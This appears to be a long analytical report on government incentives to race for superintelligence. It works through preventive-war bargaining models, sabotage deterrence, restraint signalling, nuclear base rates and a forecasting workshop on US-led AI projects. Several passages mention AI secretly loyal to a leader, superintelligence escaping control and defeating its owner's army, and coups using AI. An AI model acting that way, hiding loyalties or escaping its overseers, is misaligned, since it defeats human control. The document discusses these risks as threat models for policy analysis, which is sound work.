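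Superintelligence that arrived in the last month of a term would probably come too late for a leader to use it to stay in power. Two of the three dangers that Forethought describes, AI that openly obeys the leader and AI that is secretly loyal to someone, require AI to be in use throughout the government or the armed forces. The third, exclusive access to superhuman planning and hacking abilities, could work sooner. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. If these safeguards held, winning while in office would be worth about 1 again. They would also protect officials and officers, whose help a leader would need to build the system and whom the leader could otherwise replace once it was built.

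## How fear of a rival's rise adds to the incentive

A government can also lose power without leaving office, if a rival state becomes stronger. A government that expects this has a reason to act while it still has the advantage, even if it doesn't want to dominate anyone.

### Why a promise of restraint may fail

Because war destroys things both sides could have shared, two states that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a deal both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon gives the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes don't. A rising state would gladly promise to keep its demands modest in return for peace today, but once it is stronger it can demand more, and no higher authority can make it keep its word. The declining state foresees this and may attack while its chances are still good.

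A rival's rise can lead to war even if neither state is greedy or misreads the other. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects an invasion. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans without invading anyone, and Austrian and German leaders feared that this would destabilise Austria-Hungary from within. No one could have enforced a Russian promise not to pursue such a policy. Fearon thinks this fear didn't cause the war by itself but made German leaders much more willing to risk one.

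A country close to superintelligence would have the same difficulty. Its rivals could believe that its leaders intend to respect their independence and still doubt that the promise would last after the balance of power shifted.

### Powell's condition

Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), works out how large the shift in power must be. State 1 is rising and state 2 is declining. Each year they divide a benefit worth 1, and each values next year's benefit at a fraction δ of this year's. All present and future benefits together are worth B = 1/(1 − δ). M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what each state can expect to secure by fighting in year t. Bargaining breaks down if

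δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side is the growth in what state 1 can take by force, and the right side is the part of B that a war would destroy and so is saved by peace.

The condition follows from the best offer state 1 can make. State 1 can give up all of this year's benefit, but from later years it can credibly promise only what is left after it keeps M₁(t + 1), since it could get that much by fighting. If the whole offer is worth less than M₂(t), state 2 does better to attack.

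The table gives two illustrative cases with δ = 0.95, so B = 20. War destroys 20% of all benefits and the winner takes the rest.

| | Large shift | Small shift |
|---|---|---|
| State 1's chance of winning a war, now and next year | 40%, then 80% | 40%, then 60% |
| M₁ now | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| M₂ now | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| M₁ next year | 12.8 | 9.6 |
| Shift in power (left side) | 5.76 | 2.72 |
| What peace saves (right side) | 4 | 4 |
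| Most that state 2 can get by waiting | 7.84 | 10.88 |
| State 2's choice | Attack | Peace |

The speed of the rise matters as well as its size. If the 40-point rise happened in equal steps over five years, state 2 could get as much as 10.1 by waiting, more than the 9.6 it expects from war, provided that state 1 gave up all the benefits in the meantime.

How much war destroys matters even more. When states care about the future almost as much as the present, Powell's condition reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in state 1's chance of winning and d is the fraction of benefits that war destroys. If d is 20%, Δ must exceed 25 percentage points. If d is 50% or more, no shift is large enough, because Δ cannot exceed 100 points. In this model, a preventive attack between nuclear powers therefore makes sense only to leaders who expect to keep the war limited.

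The result also depends on who benefits from the peace. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers. In Fearon's, the rising state makes the demands, and once it is stronger it takes everything its opponent saves by not fighting. If war costs state 2 alone the same 4 units, its rival's rise from 40% to just over 43% is enough to make it attack in Fearon's version. A government that expects to have no say in the later peace therefore has far more to fear from a small decline in its relative power.

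### When the shift may never come

So far we have assumed that state 2 knows the shift is coming. With AI, the rival gains only if superintelligence arrives and the rival gets it first. Suppose there is a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives next year and, if it does, an 80% chance that the rival gets it first. A 40-point shift then has an expected size of 0.5 × 0.8 × 40 = 16 points. In the example above, state 2 attacks only if the expected shift exceeds about 28 points, so it should hold back. With a 40-point shift, it would attack only if the product of the two probabilities exceeded 71%.

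This calculation assumes that the danger passes if nothing happens next year. A danger that returns every year is worse for state 2, but it also allows state 2 to postpone its attack. Suppose state 2 now receives 60% of the benefits. Attacking today is worth 9.6. If superintelligence doesn't arrive in the meantime, waiting a year and then attacking is worth 0.6 + 0.95 × 9.6 = 9.72, which is 0.12 more than attacking today.

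If superintelligence arrives during that year, state 2's future is worth 7.2 if the rival is first. We assume it is worth 12 if state 2 is first, because state 2 then only keeps its 60%. With an 80% chance that the rival is first, the average is 8.16, which is 1.44 less than the 9.6 from attacking. Waiting is better if the chance of arrival within the year is below 0.12 / (0.95 × 1.44), or about 9%.

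If the yearly chance of superintelligence arriving is constant, a median arrival date ten years away puts that chance at about 7%, and state 2 should wait. A median five years away puts it at about 13%, and state 2 should attack now. Superintelligence eventually arrives in both cases, but an uncertain date weakens the case for attacking today, because an attack is certain to lose the year of peace and helps only if superintelligence would otherwise have arrived that year. If the two states are equally likely to be first, state 2 shouldn't attack at any rate of arrival, because the average value of arrival is then 9.6, the same as war.

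Less drastic steps can be urgent too. In the running example, accelerating now has a net incentive of +0.03 at P = 50%. If the rival would pull ahead during a year's delay, accelerating next year might raise the chance of coming first by only 12 points instead of 20. The net incentive would then be 0.5 × (0.12 − 0.10) − 0.02 = −0.01, so accelerating would be worthwhile now but not next year. At P = 5%, accelerating is a loss in either year (−0.015 now, −0.019 later), so the rival's expected gains give no reason to hurry.

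The racing gain, g, already includes the harm of coming second, so adding the full harm of a rival's dominance to g would count that harm twice. Fear of decline adds only what the government loses by waiting.

### How likely a preventive attack is

A preventive attack is the most dangerous response to a rival's rise. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) build a framework of the variables that shape the risk of preventive war and apply it to AGI. Using three scenarios for how the pressure to attack might lead to war, they judge the probability of such a war to be low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

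According to a RAND paper with nearly the same title, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, an attack is most likely if leaders think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable lead for whoever is first. Powell's condition explains why these beliefs matter together. Growth and military advantage make the shift in power large, and rapid change leaves little time for concessions to make up for it. If the lead were short, the declining state could wait for it to end.

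The condition may also help explain the finding about monopolies. Suppose a country that already has AGI has a 90% chance of winning a war now, but only a 50% chance if its rival catches up, and the war would destroy only 5% of the benefits. With δ = 0.95, attacking is worthwhile if the rival has more than about a 15% chance of catching up within the year, compared with the 71% threshold in the earlier example. The monopolist knows that AGI exists and may expect an easy victory, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to fight a costlier war over a technology that may not arrive.

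Burdette and Demelash's abstract calls the risk of war "low" but gives no numerical probability. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post that applies Fearon's theory, describes a "significant risk" of pre-emptive war. A 3% chance could fit both descriptions, and it would be enough to make accelerating a mistake in the running example. If accelerating adds more than a 1.5% chance of a war twice as bad as the prize is good, the expected loss exceeds the whole net incentive of +0.03.

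*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls large and rapid economic shifts in power "exceedingly rare". This is a reason to doubt that AI will produce one, but it also means that few past cases show how governments would respond if it did.

### Threatening sabotage

Some strategists want to use the fear of a rival's rise to prevent a race. According to Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang forecast that great powers will see a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to their survival. They argue that states will stop such projects with cyberattacks on data centres or physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. In their view, if every government expects this, none should try to win outright. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

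In the running example at P = 50%, the threat of sabotage deters a government if sabotage has more than a 60% chance of stopping the accelerated effort, which would remove both its gain and its added risk. If sabotage would remove the gain but leave a hurried and dangerous project running, a 30% chance is enough. Neither figure includes the risk of escalation, which would make the threat more effective but also more dangerous to carry out.

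In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr (2026) doubts that a government could know when to strike, because intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war and there is no obvious threshold for an attack. Suppose that in any year there is a 5% chance that the rival is making a final dash for superintelligence. If intelligence agencies detect 80% of dashes but raise a false alarm in 10% of other years, only about 30% of their alarms are real, so a government that attacked at every alarm would usually be responding to a false one.

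Mazarr adds that a state could escape the threat altogether by finishing before the strike came, which gives it a reason to hurry at the end. He also expects each side to watch the other's AI projects with near-paranoid intensity. These objections apply most strongly to physical attacks. A government might reasonably use cyber sabotage on weaker evidence, because a mistake would do less harm, though a milder attack may also be less effective at stopping the project.

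### Reassuring a rival

The leading country could instead try to make its own rise less frightening. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, model how the United States might convince a rival that it wouldn't use a decisive advantage to threaten the rival's survival. The game has three steps:

1. Chance decides whether the US government is restrained or aggressive. Only the government knows which, and it chooses a costly signal of restraint.
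2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack ends the game at a cost to both sides.
3. If there is no attack, the United States gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to use it against the rival.

Suppose each side loses 20 from war and the rival loses 100 from subordination. An aggressive US government gains 50 from dominance and a restrained one gains nothing. Without any signal, the rival attacks if it thinks the chance of subordination is above 20 / 100 = 20%.

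In this game, a restrained government can't signal its restraint by making a large sacrifice, because an aggressive government has more to gain from avoiding an attack. Both would give up as much as 20 for a gesture that prevented war. Above 20, a restrained government would rather face the war, while an aggressive one would still make the sacrifice because it expects to gain 50 later. Losses that continue into the future fail as a signal for the same reason if the government must bear them whatever it does.

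A penalty that applies only if the government breaks its promise can work. Patell and Guest call this tying hands. If the penalty is 30, an aggressive government promises restraint, avoids the rival's attack, then breaks its word and still gains 20 after the penalty. If the penalty is at least 50, even an aggressive government does as well or better by keeping the promise, so the rival has no reason to attack. The signal prevents war by making both kinds of government behave the same way, although the rival doesn't learn from it which kind it faces.

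A penalty that large is hard to find. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country might not care about its reputation abroad. They suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another jurisdiction and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. But a loss that looks huge today may look trivial to a country with superintelligence, which might also be able to take the chips back by force.

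The United States could also make its own dominance technically difficult, such as by building weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. Fearon mentions a similar, older practice in which states that gained territory let others make compensating gains to reduce the incentive for preventive war. For AI, rivals would need to verify the systems they know about and confirm that there are no secret ones.

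A restrained government may also turn aggressive before it gains the advantage. Patell and Guest find that the rival then holds back only if the chance of this is at most the loss from war divided by the loss from subordination, which is 20% here. The chance of an election bringing such a change could plausibly be higher. However, a penalty of 50 would restrain a newly aggressive government as well as an old one, so the 20% limit matters only if the new leaders value dominance more highly than the penalty or if the rival was relying on the old leaders' character.

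A rival is easier to reassure while it is unsure about the technology. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 60% chance that the United States would use it. The rival's estimated chance of subordination is 15%, and it holds back. If the first two estimates rise to 90%, that chance becomes 49%. To keep the rival holding back, the United States would then have to persuade it that the chance of the advantage being used is below about 25%. Some signals could make this harder. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for secret AI weapons might suggest that such weapons are coming.

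### If the rival believes the same things

Katzke and Futerman use the fear of a rival's rise as an argument against racing. If superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage and states understand this, as the usual case for a race assumes, then a rival has a reason to attack the leading project. Katzke and Futerman see only a few ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rival might not have noticed what is at stake, but then it isn't racing for superintelligence either. The leader might hide its project, but the data centres are probably too large to conceal. Or the rival might expect to win, which implies a race so close that nobody has time for safety. The leader also faces a dilemma over espionage, because a rival can keep up by stealing the technology, but has more reason to attack if it can't.

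The same assumptions raise the risk of losing control. The sudden leap that would make superintelligence decisive would also leave little time to learn how to control it, and a system able to defeat any army could also defeat its owner's army. A government that raises its estimate of g because it expects a sudden leap should also raise its estimate of c. Katzke and Futerman add the risk of a coup by whoever controls the system.

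One reply is that a government may doubt that its rival shares these beliefs. Suppose acceleration would create a 10% chance of a war of severity 2 if the rival also expects a decisive advantage, and no chance of war if it doesn't. With the other inputs from the running example at P = 50%, accelerating remains worthwhile only if the chance that the rival shares the belief is below 15%. A government that thinks the chance is this low may have little reason to fear that the rival is racing, but it could still want dominance for its own sake. It might also worry that the rival will reach superintelligence while pursuing ordinary economic uses of AI. Racing openly could change the rival's mind and create the risk of war that the government had dismissed.

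Doubt about the rival's beliefs also makes mutual restraint harder, though how much harder depends on the danger of building superintelligence. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If defeat is as bad as losing control, the United States builds, and it would refrain only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. Their illustrative payoff table assumes much greater danger. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and restraint against a racing rival 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. Weak verification might be enough if both governments see the danger this way, but not if one thinks the risk is closer to 10%.

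## What governments have done in comparable cases

A payoff model shows what a government would do if it weighed exactly what the model includes. But real governments misjudge, run out of time, or refuse to do things that seem to be in their interest. Their past conduct gives a separate estimate of what they would do that doesn't depend on guesses about the value of winning. A base rate is how often something happened in a defined set of comparable past cases. For example, if states had attacked two of every ten rival weapons programmes, the base rate of attack would be 20%.

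### Building a base rate

Most of the work in counting comparable cases comes before the count itself. Attacks on nuclear programmes show why, and are also the nearest precedent for an attack on a rival's AI project.

Anyone counting comparable cases first has to define the behaviour being counted. Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, finds that attackers have targeted nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941. But his list includes different kinds of attack. British commandos raided a heavy water plant in Norway in 1942, during the Second World War. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr in the 1980s as part of a campaign against Iranian industry. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*, count only two peacetime strikes up to January 2012: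 Israel's raids on the Osiraq reactor in Iraq in 1981 and on a reactor in Syria in 2007.

Doreen Horschig uses a broader definition in her data for *Turning a Blind Eye*, which includes sabotage, cyber weapons and the killing of scientists or officials. She finds that assassination was the most common method between 1942 and 2023. A government needs a broad count like hers if it is worried about hackers in its data centres, and the narrow count if it is worried about missiles.

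The set of cases should be fixed before anyone looks at the outcomes. Otherwise it tends to form around the famous examples, which are famous because something happened. Philipp Bleek, in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?* (2017), offers a ready-made set. He finds that 31 countries at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 launched one and 10 acquired deliverable weapons. (One announcement of Bleek's paper says 16 launched one, which hardly affects the rates below.)

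The set must also include cases where governments did not act, which are harder to find. Fuhrmann describes seven countries whose nuclear programmes other states seriously considered attacking in peacetime but had not attacked when he wrote: China, North Korea, Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran. President Kennedy's options against China included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, and India called it off at the last minute.

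Finally, a base rate depends on the period it covers, because a programme that has not been attacked may be attacked later. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, so a count that stops in 2012 misclassifies Iran. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than media coverage implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. By 2025 the two countries had exchanged missile strikes, so the attack fits their explanation better than their forecast.

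### Estimating from a handful of cases

Two attacks on 17 programmes is a raw rate of 12%. With so few cases, one more attack would have raised it by half. Laplace's rule, which gave the rough estimate for the American nuclear monopoly, makes some allowance for this:

estimate = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

Here it gives 3/19, or 16%. A "success" is simply a case in which the behaviour occurred.

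The rule follows from assuming, before seeing any cases, that every rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the rate has a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1. The average of this distribution is Laplace's estimate, and its middle 90%, which most spreadsheets can calculate, is a natural uncertainty range. For 2 successes in 17 cases, the range is 5–31%. If the behaviour has never occurred in n cases, the top of the range is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), which is 24% for ten cases and 78% for one.

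The table applies the rule to several versions of the nuclear record up to January 2012. It assumes that Bleek's 17 programmes include every programme that came under attack.

| Set of cases | Attacked | Total | Laplace estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that explored the bomb, peacetime attacks | 2 | 31 | 9% | 3–18% |
| Programmes launched, peacetime attacks | 2 | 17 | 16% | 5–31% |
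| Programmes launched, wartime attacks included | 4 | 17 | 26% | 12–44% |
| Programmes that a rival attacked or seriously considered attacking in peacetime | 2 | 9 | 27% | 9–51% |
| Countries that already had nuclear weapons, peacetime attacks | 0 | 10 | 8% | 0–24% |

Adding the 2025 strikes raises the second row to 21% and the fourth to 36%. The third row stays at 26% because it already included Iran.

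These figures cover the whole life of a programme, which may be decades, so the 16% cannot be compared directly with a government's ten-year forecast. If the 17 programmes lasted 15 years on average, an illustrative figure, two attacks in 255 programme-years would imply a rate of about 1.2% a year, or 11% over ten years.

Laplace's rule also assumes that the cases are independent and alike. Israel carried out both peacetime attacks before 2012, so the record may be better evidence about Israel than about states in general. The rule also tends to overestimate the probability of events that have never happened. With no cases at all, it gives 50%, which is far too high for most things a government might do. The whole 8% in the last row of the table comes from the imaginary success the rule adds.

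That row is still the closest match for the United States and China, since both have nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann finds that attacks are more likely when the two states have fought before and the target is authoritarian, and every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy. The United States and China fought in Korea, so an attack by either would meet the first condition, but only an American attack would meet the second, because China is authoritarian.

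It is also unclear how much the fear of retaliation has restrained attackers. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) analyse attacks and serious plans to attack nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000, and conclude that neither expected retaliation nor international condemnation deterred states. Yet Fuhrmann attributes the United States' decisions not to attack the Chinese and North Korean programmes partly to the expected military consequences. The statistical result concerns targets without nuclear weapons, so it can't show how a government would respond to the threat of nuclear retaliation.

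### Would Washington run the project itself?

Forecasters often start from base rates and then adjust for whatever makes the new case different. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a rare attempt to do this for AI. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy met online for three hours. The experts' past employers included the Department of Defense, the CIA and two large AI companies.

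The organisers asked participants how likely it is that a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that this AI appears in the United States by the end of 2035. They call such a system AIR-10. With it, a leading research team could do in one week what would take it ten weeks without any AI developed since 2022.

Here, "led" means that the government decides when development starts and stops and also acquires the finished model. A law that made a company hand over a copy would not be enough, and neither would a president's power to halt a training run.

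The workshop followed the IDEA protocol, which stands for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate":

1. Each participant privately entered a probability, a 90% range and reasons.
2. The participants saw one another's answers under pseudonyms.
3. They received data on past innovations and could revise their answers.
4. They discussed their disagreements with a facilitator.
5. They gave final answers, which the organisers averaged.

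The organisers chose IDEA because, unlike the older Delphi method, it does not require a group to reach a consensus. They thought a consensus on such a hard question would give a false sense of certainty.

The data covered 35 American innovations in five classes. For each class, the organisers calculated the share that came from projects meeting their definition of government-led.

| Class | Government-led | Why AI might belong to it |
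|---|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of US GDP | 78% | It may be too expensive for private companies |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% | It is hard to build and the payoff is uncertain |
| Dual-use technologies | 57% | It can do both good and harm |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% | It affects many industries |
| Past AI breakthroughs | 23% | Private companies have led so far |

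Participants could also weight the classes in an interactive tool. With equal weights, the tool gave a 59% chance of a government-led project and a 90% range of 21–88%.

The participants' median estimates averaged 34%, which in odds is nearly two thirds lower than the tool's estimate. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%, and the average 90% range ran from 11% to 61%. The data alone would give the same 34% if past AI breakthroughs received 70% of the weight and the other four classes shared the rest equally.

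Four participants doubted that the government could act in time if AIR-10 arrived within a few years, and four said that Washington would rather support private companies than replace them. Three argued the other way, citing national security, especially if China seemed to be catching up. If the first argument is right, the November 2026 forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 should lower the estimate, because there would be less time to set up a project.

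It is hard to tell how much the base rates influenced the participants. Eight of the eleven wrote that the data led them to raise their estimates. But the changes were small on average, and the first answers predicted the last ones closely, with an R² of 0.9. R² measures whether people kept their positions relative to one another, so it would be 1 even if everyone had moved up by the same ten points. The participants also saw each other's forecasts shortly before the data, so the two influences are hard to separate.

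The participants didn't become more certain either. The average width of their ranges went from 48.9 to 50.1 percentage points. Of the two participants with the lowest final estimates, one went from a range of 2–16% to 0–35%, and the other from 0–25% to 1–40%.

The group also divided its 34% among five kinds of project:

- a government-led consortium of several laboratories (14%)
- a single private contractor (9%)
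- a government laboratory (4%)
- a company nationalised partway through (4%)
- a company legally compelled to build the system (3%)

None of the 35 past innovations came from nationalisation. Applying Laplace's rule to 0 cases in 35 gives an estimate of 1/37, or about 3%, which is close to the group's 4%.

Participants put the chance that the armed forces or intelligence agencies would control a successful government-led project at 46%. The historical classes average 77% on this point, but the organisers hadn't yet calculated that figure, so nobody saw it. The group's estimates were well below the historical rate on both questions, including the one for which participants had seen the historical data.

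The 34% counts only government projects that finish first, so it leaves out a federal project that loses to a private company and understates the chance that the government will try. If a government project, once started, had a 60% chance of finishing first, 34% would imply a 57% chance of starting one. A state-run project isn't necessarily a sign of racing, since a government might take over development to slow it down.

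*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* acknowledges that there is little evidence on how accurate such exercises are over years or decades. It also cites a Metaculus forecast of 13% that a government project will develop "transformative AI". The workshop asked a different question, so disagreement alone doesn't explain the gap between that figure and the workshop's 34%.

### Rising powers and war

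The best-known base rate for relations between the United States and China comes from the political scientist Graham Allison. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* summarises his sixteen cases from the past 500 years in which a major rising power challenged a major ruling one. Twelve ended in war. Laplace's rule gives a 72% chance that another such case would end in war, with a 90% range of 54–88%.

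In *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, Richard Hanania objects to unclear definitions, omitted variables and biased selection. Accepting any one of these objections can change the number a good deal.

Selection matters because rises that end peacefully give historians less to write about and are easier to overlook. If Allison missed eight peaceful cases, the record becomes 12 wars in 24 cases and the estimate falls to 50%. The definitions are also loose enough to include rivalries with little risk of war. Hanania (2021) notes that the latest case in the set is Germany's rivalry with Britain and France at the end of the twentieth century. These countries were allies, and hardly anyone expected them to fight.

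The obvious factor left out is nuclear weapons. Only two of the sixteen cases, the Cold War and that European rivalry, came after 1945, and both stayed peaceful. Zero wars in two cases gives an estimated 25% chance of war, with a range of 2–63%. These newer cases resemble the present one more closely, but two are too few to narrow the estimate much.

Allison's figure also covers a long period and any kind of war. If a rivalry lasts 40 years and the danger is constant, a 72% chance of war over the whole rivalry works out to about 27% over ten years. Some of those wars will have begun for reasons unrelated to a shift in power, and in others the rising state may have attacked first. A government accelerating its AI programme would want to know the chance that a declining power starts a preventive war within a decade, which must be lower than 27%.

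Hanania observes that Allison's own appendix discusses the complaint that his set of cases is too small. A small set can still be useful as a warning, but it can't support a forecast as precise as 75%.

### Weapons that states did without

Governments don't always pursue an advantage. Of the 31 countries that explored nuclear weapons, 14 never launched a programme, which gives a Laplace estimate of 45% for the probability of stopping at that stage. Seven more launched programmes but never acquired deliverable weapons. Not all of those seven chose to stop, because bombing or defeat in war can also end a programme.

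An old intelligence assessment comes closer to testing whether incentives lead to action. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the CIA predicted that ten more nations had the potential and the incentives to go nuclear, according to an article on the American history site Bunk. Since then, only North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa have acquired the bomb, and South Africa later dismantled its six warheads. Even if all three were on the CIA's list, only 3 of the 10 nations on it acquired the bomb. Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 33%, with a range of 14–56%.

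This suggests that outsiders who see a strong incentive may be missing something, such as the drawbacks of acting or the protection of an ally. But most of the countries that held back were middling powers, and several could rely on an American guarantee. All five current permanent members of the UN Security Council built nuclear weapons, which gives an estimate of 86% for the chance that such a country builds them, with a range of 61–99%. The United States and China belong to this group, and neither has a stronger ally to protect it.

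The nuclear record also leaves out decisions to reject the bomb before exploring it, so a government that dismissed the idea in a single meeting may not appear among the 31. Nobody keeps a complete list of the other weapons that states could have built and didn't. The rate of restraint across all technologies is probably higher than these counts suggest, though no one knows by how much.

### Choosing among the sets

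The reference class problem is that a single case belongs to many sets, and each set can have a different base rate. The estimated chance of a US-China war is 72% if we group the rivalry with all of Allison's cases and 25% if we group it only with those after 1945. A government-led AI project has a base rate of 78% if we treat it as a megaproject and 23% if we treat it as an AI breakthrough. More counting can't settle which set to use, because the counts are correct in every set.

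*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* sensibly treats a shared feature as relevant if it is correlated with the outcome. High cost plausibly makes government leadership more likely, so megaprojects are a useful comparison. A shared first letter would be irrelevant because it has no bearing on who leads. However, relevant features can conflict. In this case, high cost suggests that government will lead, while the private sector's existing lead suggests that it won't.

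Narrowing the set until it matches the present case exactly leaves it empty, because no past rivalry involved two nuclear-armed states racing for superintelligence. Laplace's rule would then return its uninformative 50%. The better approach is to use several imperfect sets and give more weight to the closer ones. If a government gives three quarters of the weight to the nuclear-age rivalries and the rest to the whole of Allison's set, it estimates a 37% chance of war over the length of the rivalry. Equal weights give 49%.

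The weights are a matter of judgement, and a government that already wants to race can choose the ones that suit it. Writing them down before calculating the rates makes this harder. Reporting the result for each set as well as the average also helps, because the range around a single estimate covers only the chance error from a small sample. For war between rising and ruling powers, switching from one set to the other changes the estimate by 47 points, which is more than the full width of the range around Allison's figure.

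### Does superintelligence belong with electricity?

The choice of comparable cases also affects whether AI looks like a race that a country can win. Scott Alexander, in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, considers electricity, cars and computers. Edison, Ford and Gates grew rich, and some of their home regions became important centres of industry. But the balance of power between countries didn't change, and every developed country now has all three technologies. If AI is a normal transformative technology, he argues, a country that falls behind can steal the advances and catch up.

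He treats nuclear weapons as an exception because a country slightly behind in the nuclear race had only ordinary bombs, whereas one slightly behind in stealth aircraft still has stealth aircraft that are slightly worse. He credits the brief American lead with winning the Second World War, but that is an overstatement because Germany had already surrendered. Even with nuclear weapons, the winner's monopoly lasted only four years.

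Electricity, cars and computers, the three examples Alexander uses, produced no lasting national winner. If we treat them as a sample, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance that the next such technology will produce one. Adding Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution as a success raises the estimate to 33%. But Alexander chose his examples to illustrate an argument, and another writer could choose differently, so three or four cases like these can't establish a base rate. They do show that anyone who calls AI development a "race" needs to justify the word.

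The usual defence is that superintelligence, unlike electricity, could set off an intelligence explosion. Alexander accepts this exception. He writes that in a sudden take-off, a country six months ahead might gain fusion power and starships overnight. He is sceptical that this will happen with current methods, because computing power often limits progress.

METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly through help from AI, which is some evidence for the exception. Neither cars nor electricity sped up their own development so directly. But a doubling is far short of an overnight leap, and it doesn't show that the acceleration will continue.

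A government can express its uncertainty by estimating how likely superintelligence is to belong to each class. In the earlier example, explosive and gradual progress were equally likely, and the chance of a lead that was both decisive and lasting was 41%. If Alexander's examples persuade the government that explosive progress has only a 10% chance, the chance of such a lead falls to 9%.

Alexander mainly objects to people who switch between the classes, calling AI an ordinary technology when someone raises its dangers and a decisive one when someone proposes a delay. Like Katzke and Futerman, he thinks that a sudden leap would also make AI harder to control. If a government uses the explosive case for g and the record of electricity for c, accelerating will look better than it would in either case alone.

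## From the size of the incentive to the chance of action

To estimate the chance that a government will accelerate, a forecaster has to combine the size of the net incentive with the record of comparable cases. The running example's net incentive of +0.03 is not itself a probability of acceleration.

### What governments believe

Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on what they perceive, so a forecaster has to use the government's own estimates in the formula, even if they look wrong.

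Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House until August 2025, told TIME for *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* that most people in the administration thought an intelligence explosion unlikely. According to TIME, the administration also doubted that AI might escape human control and worried more about losing the US lead to China. These views may have changed by October 2026, when the president named a task force after superintelligence.

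The two doubts push the net incentive in opposite directions. A government that doesn't expect an explosion has less reason to think first place is decisive, so its g is lower, and one that doesn't fear losing control has a lower c. If g falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and c falls from 0.10 to 0.01, the net incentive at P = 50% is +0.025, almost the same as before. A forecaster who adjusts only g gets −0.02, and one who adjusts only c gets +0.075.

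A change of government can also change the estimates. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that the darker view of AI risk was a "distinct possibility". He still wanted to win the race, but thought that winning required safety. His successors placed much less weight on the danger, so the White House's estimate of c probably fell when Biden left office, regardless of any change in the technology.

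Any government may find it hard to form good estimates before AGI arrives. Sarah Kreps argues in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that the dangers of the race come largely from a long period of technological ambiguity, which makes miscalculation more likely. If she is right, governments will have to decide whether to race when their estimates are least reliable.

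### Who has to agree

A government is also made up of people with different aims. An energy official whose budget grows with every new data centre may see k as negative, while a diplomat who has to calm nervous allies may see it as very high.

The incentive's effect on the chance of action depends on how many offices must agree. Suppose three offices each have a 70% chance of favouring a policy, independently of each other. The chance of action is 34% if all three must consent and 97% if any one can act alone. In practice the offices read much of the same intelligence, so they are more likely to agree with each other, and both figures move closer to 70%.

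Two policies with the same net incentive can have very different chances of happening, because one may need the consent of more parties than the other. For a state-run AI project, the White House would need money from Congress and the cooperation of companies or laboratories. Relaxing a safety rule, by contrast, may need the consent of only one agency.

### A response curve

Economists have a standard way to model choices that follow incentives imperfectly. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, assume that players choose according to relative expected utility but make errors, and that they expect others to do the same. A costly mistake is less likely than a cheap one. In the most common version, called logit, the chance of choosing to act over not acting is

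chance of acting = 1 / (1 + e^(−λN))

N is the net incentive and λ is the sensitivity, which measures how closely choices follow incentives. If λ is 0, the chance of action is 50% whatever the incentive. As λ grows, the chance of action rises more steeply around N = 0, until even a tiny positive incentive makes action almost certain.

The curve can be smooth even if governments make no errors. *Structure and Uncertainty in Discrete Choice Models* (Signorino, 2003) lists private information as another source of uncertainty. A government might calculate perfectly and still look erratic to an outsider who doesn't know everything it values. The right sensitivity therefore depends partly on what the forecaster knows. An intelligence agency that knows a leader's thinking can justify a steeper curve than a newspaper reader can.

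### Adding the base rate

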